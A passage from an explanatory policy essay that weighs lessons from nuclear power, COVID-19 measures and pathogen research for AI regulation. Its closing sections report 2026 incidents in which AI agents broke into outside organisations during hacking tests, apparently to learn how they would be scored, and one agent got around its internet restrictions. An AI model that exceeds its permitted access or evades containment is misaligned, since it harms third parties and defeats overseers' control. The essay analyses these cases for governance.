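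If the 389 plants had opened at a steady pace, they would have run for an average of 19 years by now. At 3,900 life years per plant per year, they would have saved about 29 million life years, less than a tenth of the published figure. Makarin and colleagues do not subtract the deaths from accidents at the extra reactors. At the historical rate, about four of 778 reactors (two per plant) would have suffered severe core damage over 19 years. Even if each of the four had killed 16,000 people, the loss would be around a million life years. The conclusion that the missing plants would have saved lives therefore still holds, provided they would have replaced coal.

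The draft also questions whether caution was the only cause. In the American election cycle after Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies' political donations rose by about 40 per cent relative to other firms', though the estimate is imprecise. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making more speeches against nuclear power than their colleagues, but not more speeches about health or clean air. If competitors used the accident to win business or protect jobs, they share the blame for the lost years with safety campaigners.

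Makarin and colleagues write that their estimate should not be taken literally. It is better evidence that closing or cancelling reactors does large, hidden harm than it is of the size of that harm.

### What COVID-19 restrictions achieved

Estimates for lockdowns vary even more, mainly because researchers disagree about what people would have done without orders.

Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London published the best-known favourable estimate in *Nature* in June 2020. They used deaths recorded in 11 European countries up to 4 May to estimate how many people had been infected some weeks earlier. In their model, the virus's rate of spread could change only when a government introduced a new measure. In their counterfactual, the virus kept spreading at its original rate, slowed only as people became immune. About 130,000 people had died, and they estimated that 3.1 million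 more would have died without the restrictions.

But people had begun to stay at home before governments told them to, which the model could not represent. Sweden's epidemic slowed without a lockdown. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues replied in *Nature* that the model could not reliably separate the effects of different measures, because countries had introduced them within days of each other. Vincent Chin and colleagues, including the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, applied a different model to the same data and found that lockdowns had little effect.

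Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to track visits to American shops in spring 2020 and estimate how much people cut back voluntarily. They compared neighbouring areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points.

The best-known unfavourable estimate comes from the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke. They searched thousands of papers for studies that compared death rates under stricter and milder rules, and combined the few that met their criteria. Their first version, in January 2022, reported that lockdowns had reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2 per cent. The 2023 version gave 3.2 per cent for spring 2020, or about 6,000 deaths avoided in Europe and 4,000 in the United States. Adding up the effects from separate studies of particular measures gave 10.7 per cent.

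These economists called any compulsory measure a lockdown, so a mask mandate could count as one. They excluded epidemiological models like Flaxman's and studies of whether governments acted early, though timing may matter more than strictness. Critics objected that one study dominated the average in the first version. The estimate ranged from 0.2 to 10.7 per cent across versions and methods, which suggests that it depends heavily on which papers are included.

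An invented epidemic shows how both sides can do their sums correctly and still disagree:

| What people and governments do | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 100,000 |
| People follow advice and their own fears | 20,000 |
| The government also orders a lockdown | 15,000 |

Flaxman's method would yield an estimate of 85,000 deaths prevented by the lockdown. Herby and his co-authors would estimate 5,000, because they compare lockdowns with mild policies, mostly recommendations. Someone deciding whether to order a lockdown needs the comparison with mild policies. But official warnings are a policy too, and fewer people might have stayed home without them.

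The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded in an August 2023 review that Covid-19 restrictions had reduced transmission, in some countries very effectively. They worked best when governments combined several and began while cases were few. Its review of distancing and lockdowns alone covered 338 studies. Most of this research was observational, so places with strict rules may also have differed in other ways that affected transmission. The reviewers looked mainly at infections rather than deaths and did not weigh the costs, so their report does not show that the restrictions were worthwhile.

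The restrictions almost certainly saved lives, but nobody knows how many to within a factor of ten. Much of their value also depended on whether they delayed infections until people were vaccinated, because a vaccinated person would probably survive an infection that might have killed them in either April or June 2020.

### The costs to schooling and incomes

Estimating the economic cost of lockdowns also requires a counterfactual. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, and the World Bank estimated that about 70 million more people were living in extreme poverty. Lockdown rules apparently caused only part of this, although critics often attribute all of it to them. Asger Andersen and colleagues used bank records to compare Denmark, which closed much of its economy in March 2020, with Sweden, which did not. Spending fell by about 29 per cent in Denmark and 25 per cent in Sweden, so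 fear of the virus apparently caused most of the economic damage. Critics who argue that lockdowns saved few lives because people would have stayed home anyway must accept that lockdowns also cost less than they appear to have.

Schools are different, because children could not attend a closed school, whatever their parents thought of the risk. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35 per cent of a normal school year's learning, and that children from poorer families had lost more. Sweden kept its primary schools open, and a study of pupils there found no loss in reading. Closures probably slowed the virus in the first weeks, when nobody knew how it affected children. Many governments kept schools shut for months after it was clear that children rarely became seriously ill, and the case for those closures is much weaker.

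### Vaccines and Operation Warp Speed

The evidence for vaccines is better because companies tested them in randomised trials. Pfizer and BioNTech gave about 43,000 people either their vaccine or a placebo. Eight vaccinated people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. The companies assigned people to the groups at random, so the placebo group shows directly what would have happened to the vaccinated group without the vaccine.

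Researchers still need a model to estimate deaths prevented worldwide from trial results. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines saved 19.8 million lives in their first year. They assumed that without vaccines, governments would have lifted restrictions on the same dates. But frightened people would probably have stayed home, and governments would have brought the restrictions back. Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that vaccines saved about 2.5 million lives up to late 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They assumed a lower risk of death from infection and less lasting protection from the vaccine. The first estimate is about eight times the second, but both are far larger than the number of deaths anyone has credibly attributed to the vaccines.

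Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that began in May 2020, sped up vaccines mostly by taking on financial risk, although it is often cited as proof that governments can cut through safety rules. Companies normally finish testing a vaccine before paying for a factory, because most candidates fail. The government paid for factories and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so companies could make doses during the trials. The large trials still went ahead, each with 30,000 or more volunteers.

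American regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It is unclear how much Warp Speed contributed to that pace, because Pfizer took an American purchase order but no development money, and BioNTech had support from the German government. The programme also missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, when companies had released about 64 million. Its clearest contribution was to show that a government can shorten development by spending money instead of giving up a safety test.

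### Trials that infect volunteers

Some economists and ethicists wanted to test vaccines faster by deliberately infecting people. Researchers ordinarily give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for enough of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they expose all the volunteers to the virus after giving them the vaccine or placebo, and may have an answer within weeks. Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed this for COVID-19 in March 2020, using young, healthy volunteers, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part.

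Moderna's large trial began on 27 July 2020 and gave its first results on 16 November, so a challenge trial could have saved at most about three and a half months. The real gain would have been smaller. Researchers first had to grow a suitable strain and find a dose that infected people without making them badly ill. Infecting a few dozen people in their twenties would not have revealed rare side effects or shown whether the vaccine protected people in their eighties, so regulators would still have wanted a large trial. Factories also needed time to make the doses.

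A saving of about a month is a reasonable guess. More than 90,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in January 2021, so vaccinating care homes a month earlier could have saved thousands of lives in the United States alone. Britain ran a challenge study, but it began in March 2021, after the vaccines were in use, and tested no vaccine. Researchers exposed 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29 to the virus. About half became infected and none fell seriously ill. Nobody knew in spring 2020 that the risk would be so low, but the volunteers had been willing to accept a greater risk.

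### Lind's comparison with AI

The headline of Lind's September 2026 essay calls fear of AI extinction "the new Covid panic", and the subheading says that rushed regulation is bad regulation. In the essay, Lind argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He rejects both industry self-regulation and comprehensive new rules because both treat AI as a single technology, when in his view it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He adds that most successful self-regulation has been in industries that could do the public little harm, though INPO is an obvious exception.

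The claim that a rule was rushed and the claim that the fear behind it is a panic need separate evidence, because a rushed rule can address a real danger.

COVID-19 partly supports the claim about haste. Governments closed schools within days and took far too long to reopen them. But governments that waited through February 2020 did worse than those that acted quickly. Haste did most harm when officials had no plan ready and set no date to reconsider. If that is the danger, that is a reason to write AI rules now, while legislators have time to argue about them, because they may otherwise have to write them in the week after a disaster. The United States has not rushed to regulate AI so far. More than three years after senators discussed licences with Altman, the federal government has only a voluntary accord.

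The comparison does not support the claim that the danger is exaggerated. WHO estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The danger was real even if every lockdown was a mistake, and critics of the measures mostly agree that the virus killed millions. The swine flu scare of 1976 would have been a better example for Lind's editors because the feared epidemic never came, though one false alarm is weak evidence about the next warning.

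*Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) suggests "gain-of-function" experiments as a closer comparison. In these experiments, scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Honigsbaum asks whether the prophecies about AI are overblown, and notes that experts put the chance of extinction anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. In both fields, the people doing the work create the hazard, and experts disagree about a disaster that has not happened. The US government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a special review process. The pause is an example of temporary caution, but it does not settle who was right about the risk.

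Lind's argument about existing law is stronger for some harms than others. A hospital already has to answer for a machine that misreads scans, and it makes little difference whether the machine uses AI. Liability works less well when a model causes harm before anyone has sold it for a particular use, and it doesn't work at all when a disaster leaves nobody to sue.

Lina Khan, Lind's main ally, also disagrees with him. Lind writes that she and President Trump both think existing law is adequate, but the post he quotes from her supports pursuing new efforts alongside enforcement. Khan was plainer soon afterwards in *Slippery slop*. She wants prosecutors to use current law immediately against AI companies whose systems break into other people's computers, but she also writes that "Congress will need to legislate" and suggests mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and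 breaking up the largest companies.

### Why regulators get more blame for harm than for delay

Regulators have a reason to be too cautious even when nobody panics. If they approve something that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. If they block something that would have saved people, the families of those who die seldom know that a regulator was involved. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the mid-1970s, said he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating his agency for failing to approve a drug.

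Suppose a treatment has a 99 per cent chance of saving 100 lives and a 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people. On average it saves

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 lives

An official who gets no thanks for the 100 but would lose their job over the 1,000 will be inclined to refuse it.

In April 2021 American regulators suspended Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine for ten days after six of the nearly seven million people who had received it developed a rare type of blood clot. Other vaccines were available, so the pause may have directly caused few deaths, but some people who would have accepted a one-dose vaccine may have gone unvaccinated.

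Blame can also make regulators less cautious. AIDS activists made slow drug approval a public scandal in the late 1980s, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Approvals became much faster. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems than those approved at other times, so some of the earlier caution had been useful.

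Officials avoid whichever harm people will trace to them, and the early response to COVID-19 is consistent with this. In February 2020, deaths were still hypothetical, while everyone would have noticed the disruption from cancelling events and closing borders, so ministers who feared blame had reason to wait. By April, they had more reason to fear blame for deaths from the virus than for lost schooling, which was harder to see.

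AI companies have the opposite bias from a regulator's, because they get the revenue from releasing a model while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. An overcautious regulator may partly correct for this, but the two biases will cancel out only by luck.

### When the feared harm is irreversible

The bias towards caution did damage in the case of nuclear power because the harm people feared was limited. By most estimates, even Chernobyl killed far fewer people than coal kills in an ordinary year. The bias matters less when the feared harm is permanent or much larger than the benefit of going ahead. A government that delays a safe technology by a year loses a year of its benefits and can then approve it, but it may be unable to recover from approving one that causes a catastrophe. Economists have argued since the 1970s that this difference gives waiting a value of its own,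 provided people learn something in the meantime.

A delay is worthwhile when

reduction in the chance of disaster × size of the disaster > benefit lost by waiting

This can be applied to the most extreme fear about AI, using assumptions that favour going ahead. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Imagine that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths as soon as it arrived, so that a year's delay costs 60 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. The delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by

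60 million / 8.2 billion = about 0.7 percentage points

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.07 points. Counting future generations would lower it further.

Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10 per cent would therefore accept a year's delay that reduced it to 9 per cent, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million would not accept a year's delay even if it removed the risk entirely. The decision depends on how likely the disaster is as well as how large. If only size mattered, people could justify stopping anything by describing a bad enough disaster, however unlikely.

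The delay must also reduce the risk. A year of testing might do so if researchers learn how to find dangerous faults, but a year-long pause by one company could increase the risk if a less careful rival catches up. Waiting also does permanent harm, because people die during the delay and some delays never end. Germany could have reversed its phase-out fairly easily in 2012, but it has since been dismantling the reactors.

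## Which lessons carry over to AI

A licensing rule that worked for reactors will work for AI only if AI shares the conditions the rule relied on. Several groups of researchers have tried to check this by comparing AI with industries that governments already regulate. Their studies are better evidence than one well-chosen example, but none of the researchers could measure how well a guardrail works on AI itself.

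### A review of 43 nuclear comparisons

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for articles and reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. A work qualified only if it engaged properly with a nuclear case or theory and recommended something for AI. She sorted the works into four problem areas:

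| Problem area | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Physicists' attempts at secrecy; the first plans for international control | Spies got into the Manhattan Project, so don't leave safety work to the last moment and count on secrecy |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Spending on safety can raise the risk if it encourages people to use an immature system sooner |
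| International institutions | The IAEA and arms treaties | Inspectors may find computer chips easier to check than software |
| Domestic safety | Reactor licensing, liability law and accident reporting | Developers should show that their risks are below set limits |

Hatz cites only seven works on domestic safety, the part of the literature that concerns civil nuclear power, and calls them "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. Some of this optimism may come from how works were selected, because Hatz left out those that made no recommendations, and a researcher who decided that reactor regulation offers no lessons for AI would be less likely to write a paper about it. Calling these frameworks "proven" also assumes that regulation made reactors safe, which the accident record can't establish.

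Hatz's main argument is that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ a great deal. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn people what to avoid, and make bold proposals respectable enough to discuss. Only the warnings are evidence about what would happen with AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. A country that is behind in AI would probably react the same way to a similar plan, because the Soviet objection was not specific to nuclear technology. Hatz also cites the early plans for international control as a precedent for ambitious AI proposals. Those plans may well inspire some proposals, but they failed, so they give no reason to expect a new one to succeed.

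### Who should check AI companies

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft certification, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They scored each industry with rough proxies, such as the length of its technical standards and the number of news stories about its risks. Governments did more of the checking themselves where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, and where the information was secret or expensive to verify. Private auditors did more where there were many products and the hazards were small, as with radio equipment.

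Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should run the most sensitive AI tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings. Private firms could check a company's management and security under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of government staff for this. The researchers looked at who does the auditing in nine cases but did not measure whether it works. They assumed that an auditor will be effective if it suits the industry. But a regulator that suits its industry can still miss serious problems, as the NRC did with the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

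Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that regulators can't directly audit a large AI model against rules, because most of its behaviour comes out of training and nobody specifies it. A pump, by comparison, has a specification that an engineer can check it against. They still want an expert agency with licensing powers and the ability to intervene quickly, and Hatz reports that they want it to have deep technical knowledge. The NRC had the plans of every reactor and still tested Three Mile Island's operators on the wrong things. An AI agency would have no such plans, so its staff would need to do research as well as inspections.

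Judge and colleagues also recommend formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. Nobody can do this for today's frontier models, so the recommendation depends on research into different kinds of AI.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law-review note, draws on the Industrial Revolution to argue, similarly, that rules for new technologies succeed only when they include technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. It criticizes S.B. 1047, a California bill on large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, for falling short of that standard. Agreement across such different periods is mildly reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if these works had also looked for expert, adaptable regulators that failed.

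### How oversight decays

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied regimes meant to stop theft and sabotage in industries such as chemicals, electricity and health care. It found that each regime needs an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. The report is most useful for its record of what happened when one of these was weak.

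- **Electricity.** An industry body ran voluntary standards for the American grid, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.
- **Health records.** The number of federal investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 at one point, while breaches rose sharply.
- **Payment cards.** Some of the scanning tools that check shops' computers missed known weaknesses, so insecure businesses received certificates.
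- **Chemical plants.** The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. In 2023 the law behind the whole programme expired.

Companies publish little about their security, so Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regime protects best. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Their report is better evidence of how oversight fails than of how to make it work. The electricity case looks most like the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, and suggests that such an arrangement may not become binding until after a large failure.

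The report sets out four options for AI, from government standards for every high-risk developer to voluntary cooperation. One of the middle options would let only approved companies sell AI to the federal government. It would be fairly easy to introduce, but a company could avoid it by giving up federal customers.

### Choosing the comparison

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), another RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer argues that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If dangerous AI needs enormous resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, an international regime like the nuclear one may suit it. If it is dangerous but cheap, genetic engineering is a closer match. Low-risk AI could be governed like the internet, whose developers largely wrote its standards.

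He cites encryption as a warning. The US government tried to limit the spread of software that scrambles messages, first with export controls, but failed because people could copy the code and American law protects free speech. A government that tried to recall an AI model after its developer had published it would face much the same problem.

Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them. For *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues instead searched every US federal agency for relevant cases, and they believe they were the first to do so. Their results include the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Reserve and the office that licenses commercial rocket launches, none of which comes up as often in arguments about AI as the NRC or the IAEA. A systematic search like this makes it harder for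 advocates to pick only the histories that suit them.

### The conditions that guardrails depended on

The histories of nuclear power and pandemics point to seven conditions that helped or hindered guardrails. AI changes so fast that assessing it against these conditions requires recent evidence. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, published in September, puts the largest data center at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large reactor. A facility that size is hard to hide. But developers publish "open" models that anyone can download. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports the company's claim that its new open model scores 46 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability. The best closed model scored 58 that month.

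The British government has evidence on both the speed of AI progress and AI failure rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that the length of task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling about every four months. The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

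| Condition | Nuclear power | Pandemics | AI in late 2026 | Source for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trackable physical inputs | Yes: uranium and fixed sites | No for natural viruses; partly for laboratory samples | Partly: data centres, but not copied models | Epoch AI; Hatz |
| Few operators | Yes | No operator | Few at the frontier, many using open models | Stein and colleagues; SiliconANGLE |
| Visible failures | Meltdowns yes, cracks and bad habits no | Often only after the virus has spread | Sometimes late, even for the developer | OpenAI's incident report, discussed below |
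| Known failure rates | For parts, not for meltdowns | Very rough | In tests only, and they differ between models | The Next Web |
| Slow change | Yes, over decades | No, once an outbreak starts | No | UK AI Security Institute |
| Agreed harms | Yes for meltdowns, no for low doses of radiation | Yes for deaths, no for the value of restrictions | No | Hatz |
| A shaping accident | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | SARS in Taiwan, MERS in South Korea | Possibly the July 2026 intrusion | METR's investigation, discussed below |

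Different guardrails depend on different conditions in this table. A legal limit on the probability of disaster requires known failure rates, which AI has only from tests. Licensing the training of frontier models depends mainly on having trackable inputs and few operators, and AI partly meets both conditions. Industry peer review depends on companies fearing one another's accidents. Readiness to respond can work even if nobody knows who caused an emergency or how likely it was, but someone has to notice the emergency in time.

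### The critics and their reply from hardware

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes one of the fullest cases against nuclear comparisons. It argues that AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a few suppliers can withhold, but AI requires no equivalent material, and people can copy a model indefinitely. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. Other critics whom Hatz cites add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research, and that AI develops faster than institutions can respond.

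These critics mostly accept that nuclear safeguards worked. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) calls the IAEA "extraordinarily successful" in its inspections, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. The critics object that AI lacks the conditions that made this success possible.

The criticism is mainly about stopping the spread of weapons, and much of it doesn't apply to reactor safety. The NRC can license companies that want to build power plants legally without controlling the world's uranium. AI Frontiers even lists the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before anyone may sell them, among its preferred models. A reader could therefore accept the whole article and still support licensing AI.

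Uncertainty about AI's future is a weaker objection to the nuclear comparison. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that nuclear energy's prospects looked just as uncertain to the people who designed its international rules. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* compares AI to nuclear winter, the complicated and uncertain disruption that might follow a nuclear war, rather than to the war itself. Someone who expects AI to cause that kind of harm would put more effort into resilience.

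The best reply to the critics is that advanced chips come from very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. Hatz cites research by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who argue that governments could use this concentration much as they use control of nuclear material. They acknowledge that hidden chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of a finished model has no nuclear equivalent. AI Frontiers adds that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and predicts that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up.

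Hardware controls will also weaken as training becomes more efficient. S.B. 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. After five years, an equally capable model would need only

10²⁶ / 2⁵ = about 3 × 10²⁴

calculations, and the bill would no longer cover it. A government could lower the threshold each year, but it would then have more and more developers to supervise. Tracking chips is therefore a good way to find out who can build the most capable models now. It gives much less control over models of the same ability a few years later.

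### Pathogen research and the Asilomar pause

A natural pandemic has no developer to regulate, so the closest counterpart to an AI company is a laboratory that studies or alters dangerous microbes. Its scientists create some of the risk and can choose to stop the work that creates it.

By 1974, biologists had learned to move genes between organisms and worried that an altered microbe might spread cancer. That year, a small committee asked researchers everywhere to halt certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under restrictions. Vermeer treats the pause as a success and quotes Paul Berg, who led the committee, as saying that academic and industrial laboratories "universally observed" it. Berg had some interest in remembering the pause well, but historians generally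 agree that it held.

It helped that the field was small, the scientists agreed that there was a risk, and everyone understood that the halt was temporary. A later attempt at restraint went worse. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite his country's rules and earlier calls for a moratorium. Some colleagues had known and did not stop him. When scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium on such births, other leading researchers opposed it.

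AI in 2023 resembled the second case more than the first. In March, an open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading company did. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* says that self-policing by technical experts is "never enough". That claim is too strong for the months before Asilomar, though even the scientists involved soon relied on government guidelines.

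Government oversight of pathogen research has also left a gap for privately funded work. The 2017 review process for gain-of-function experiments covered only work that the health department paid for, and it examined only a few projects in its first five years. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy, and told them to plan oversight of privately funded work as well. AI companies pay for their own research, so conditions attached to grants would barely affect them.

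### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

The Asilomar scientists wanted stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into four levels of physical containment, which developed into the four biosafety levels that laboratories use today. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out what the company would do as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic said it had modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels.

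| Level | Laboratories | Anthropic's 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease, such as salmonella | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
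| 4 | Deadly microbes with few treatments, such as Ebola | Not yet defined |

Anthropic kept the most useful part of the biosafety scheme, which is deciding on precautions before the danger arrives. It also kept the rule that no one may proceed without the required precautions. A laboratory without level 4 facilities may not grow Ebola, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous before it had the matching safeguards.

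It lost at least four other things.

1. **An outside rule-maker.** The NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish the laboratory levels. For genetic experiments, the NIH also requires a review committee that includes at least two people from outside the institution. Anthropic wrote its own levels, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant.
2. **Known hazards.** Doctors had seen Ebola kill people before anyone assigned it to a level. An AI company has to discover what its own model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a new model because it could not rule out that the model might help someone make a biological weapon, as Mitch and colleagues note. It was a cautious decision, but the company was placing the model in a category without knowing whether it belonged there.
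3. **Containment.** The purpose of a level 4 laboratory is to keep the virus inside. An AI company makes money by giving millions of people access to its model, so most of its precautions have to work while strangers are using it.
4. **Consequences.** American laboratories can lose federal grants for breaking the NIH's rules, and mishandling the most dangerous microbes can be a crime. When Anthropic adopted its policy, breaking it carried no comparable penalty, and the company could rewrite it.

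The laboratory system is far from perfect. In 2004, workers at a Beijing institute caught SARS through the institute's research, and the resulting outbreak killed one person. In 2014, dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax after colleagues failed to kill the bacteria in a sample before sending it to less secure laboratories. Outside rules and physical barriers did not prevent these mistakes, so a company's own policy will not prevent every mistake either.

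### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The AI policy newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

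There is a serious argument for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead. But competition was already intense when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. A pledge that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep gives little protection in a race, when it is most needed. The history of the grid's voluntary standards gives some reason to expect that such pledges will be dropped. A laboratory without level 4 facilities can't exempt itself from needing them just because a rival is about to publish first.

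### The incidents of 2026 as warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation published in August by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seem to have mainly been trying to understand how the test would score them.

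The failure was visible, but not at first to the company responsible. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably to blame, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ten days later, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had found similar breaches dating back to April. The first incident may have served as a warning that led a competitor to look for its own, but the timing alone can't prove that.

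The companies then paused some of their work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic did this six months after withdrawing its pledge, so a company may still pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't count on it.

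The pauses did not prevent another failure. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions. This time OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. A week later Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

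These incidents have worked better as warnings than the one at Davis-Besse in 1977, which no other plant heard about before Three Mile Island. The AI companies published what had happened within weeks, let outsiders investigate and gave up some revenue. But OpenAI had a second escape two months after the first, so its response to the July incident was either incomplete or aimed at the wrong fault.

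Governments have done less. Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. This could matter because the commission, like Kemeny's investigators after Three Mile Island but unlike METR, can demand documents. In late September the United States and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. President Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI. In early October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

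It is too early to say whether the July intrusion will shape AI regulation as Three Mile Island shaped nuclear regulation. The intrusion did far less visible harm than Three Mile Island, where there was an evacuation and people could see the ruined reactor on television. New York passed its RAISE Act before any of these incidents, so the law was not a response to them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers of the largest models to report serious safety incidents.
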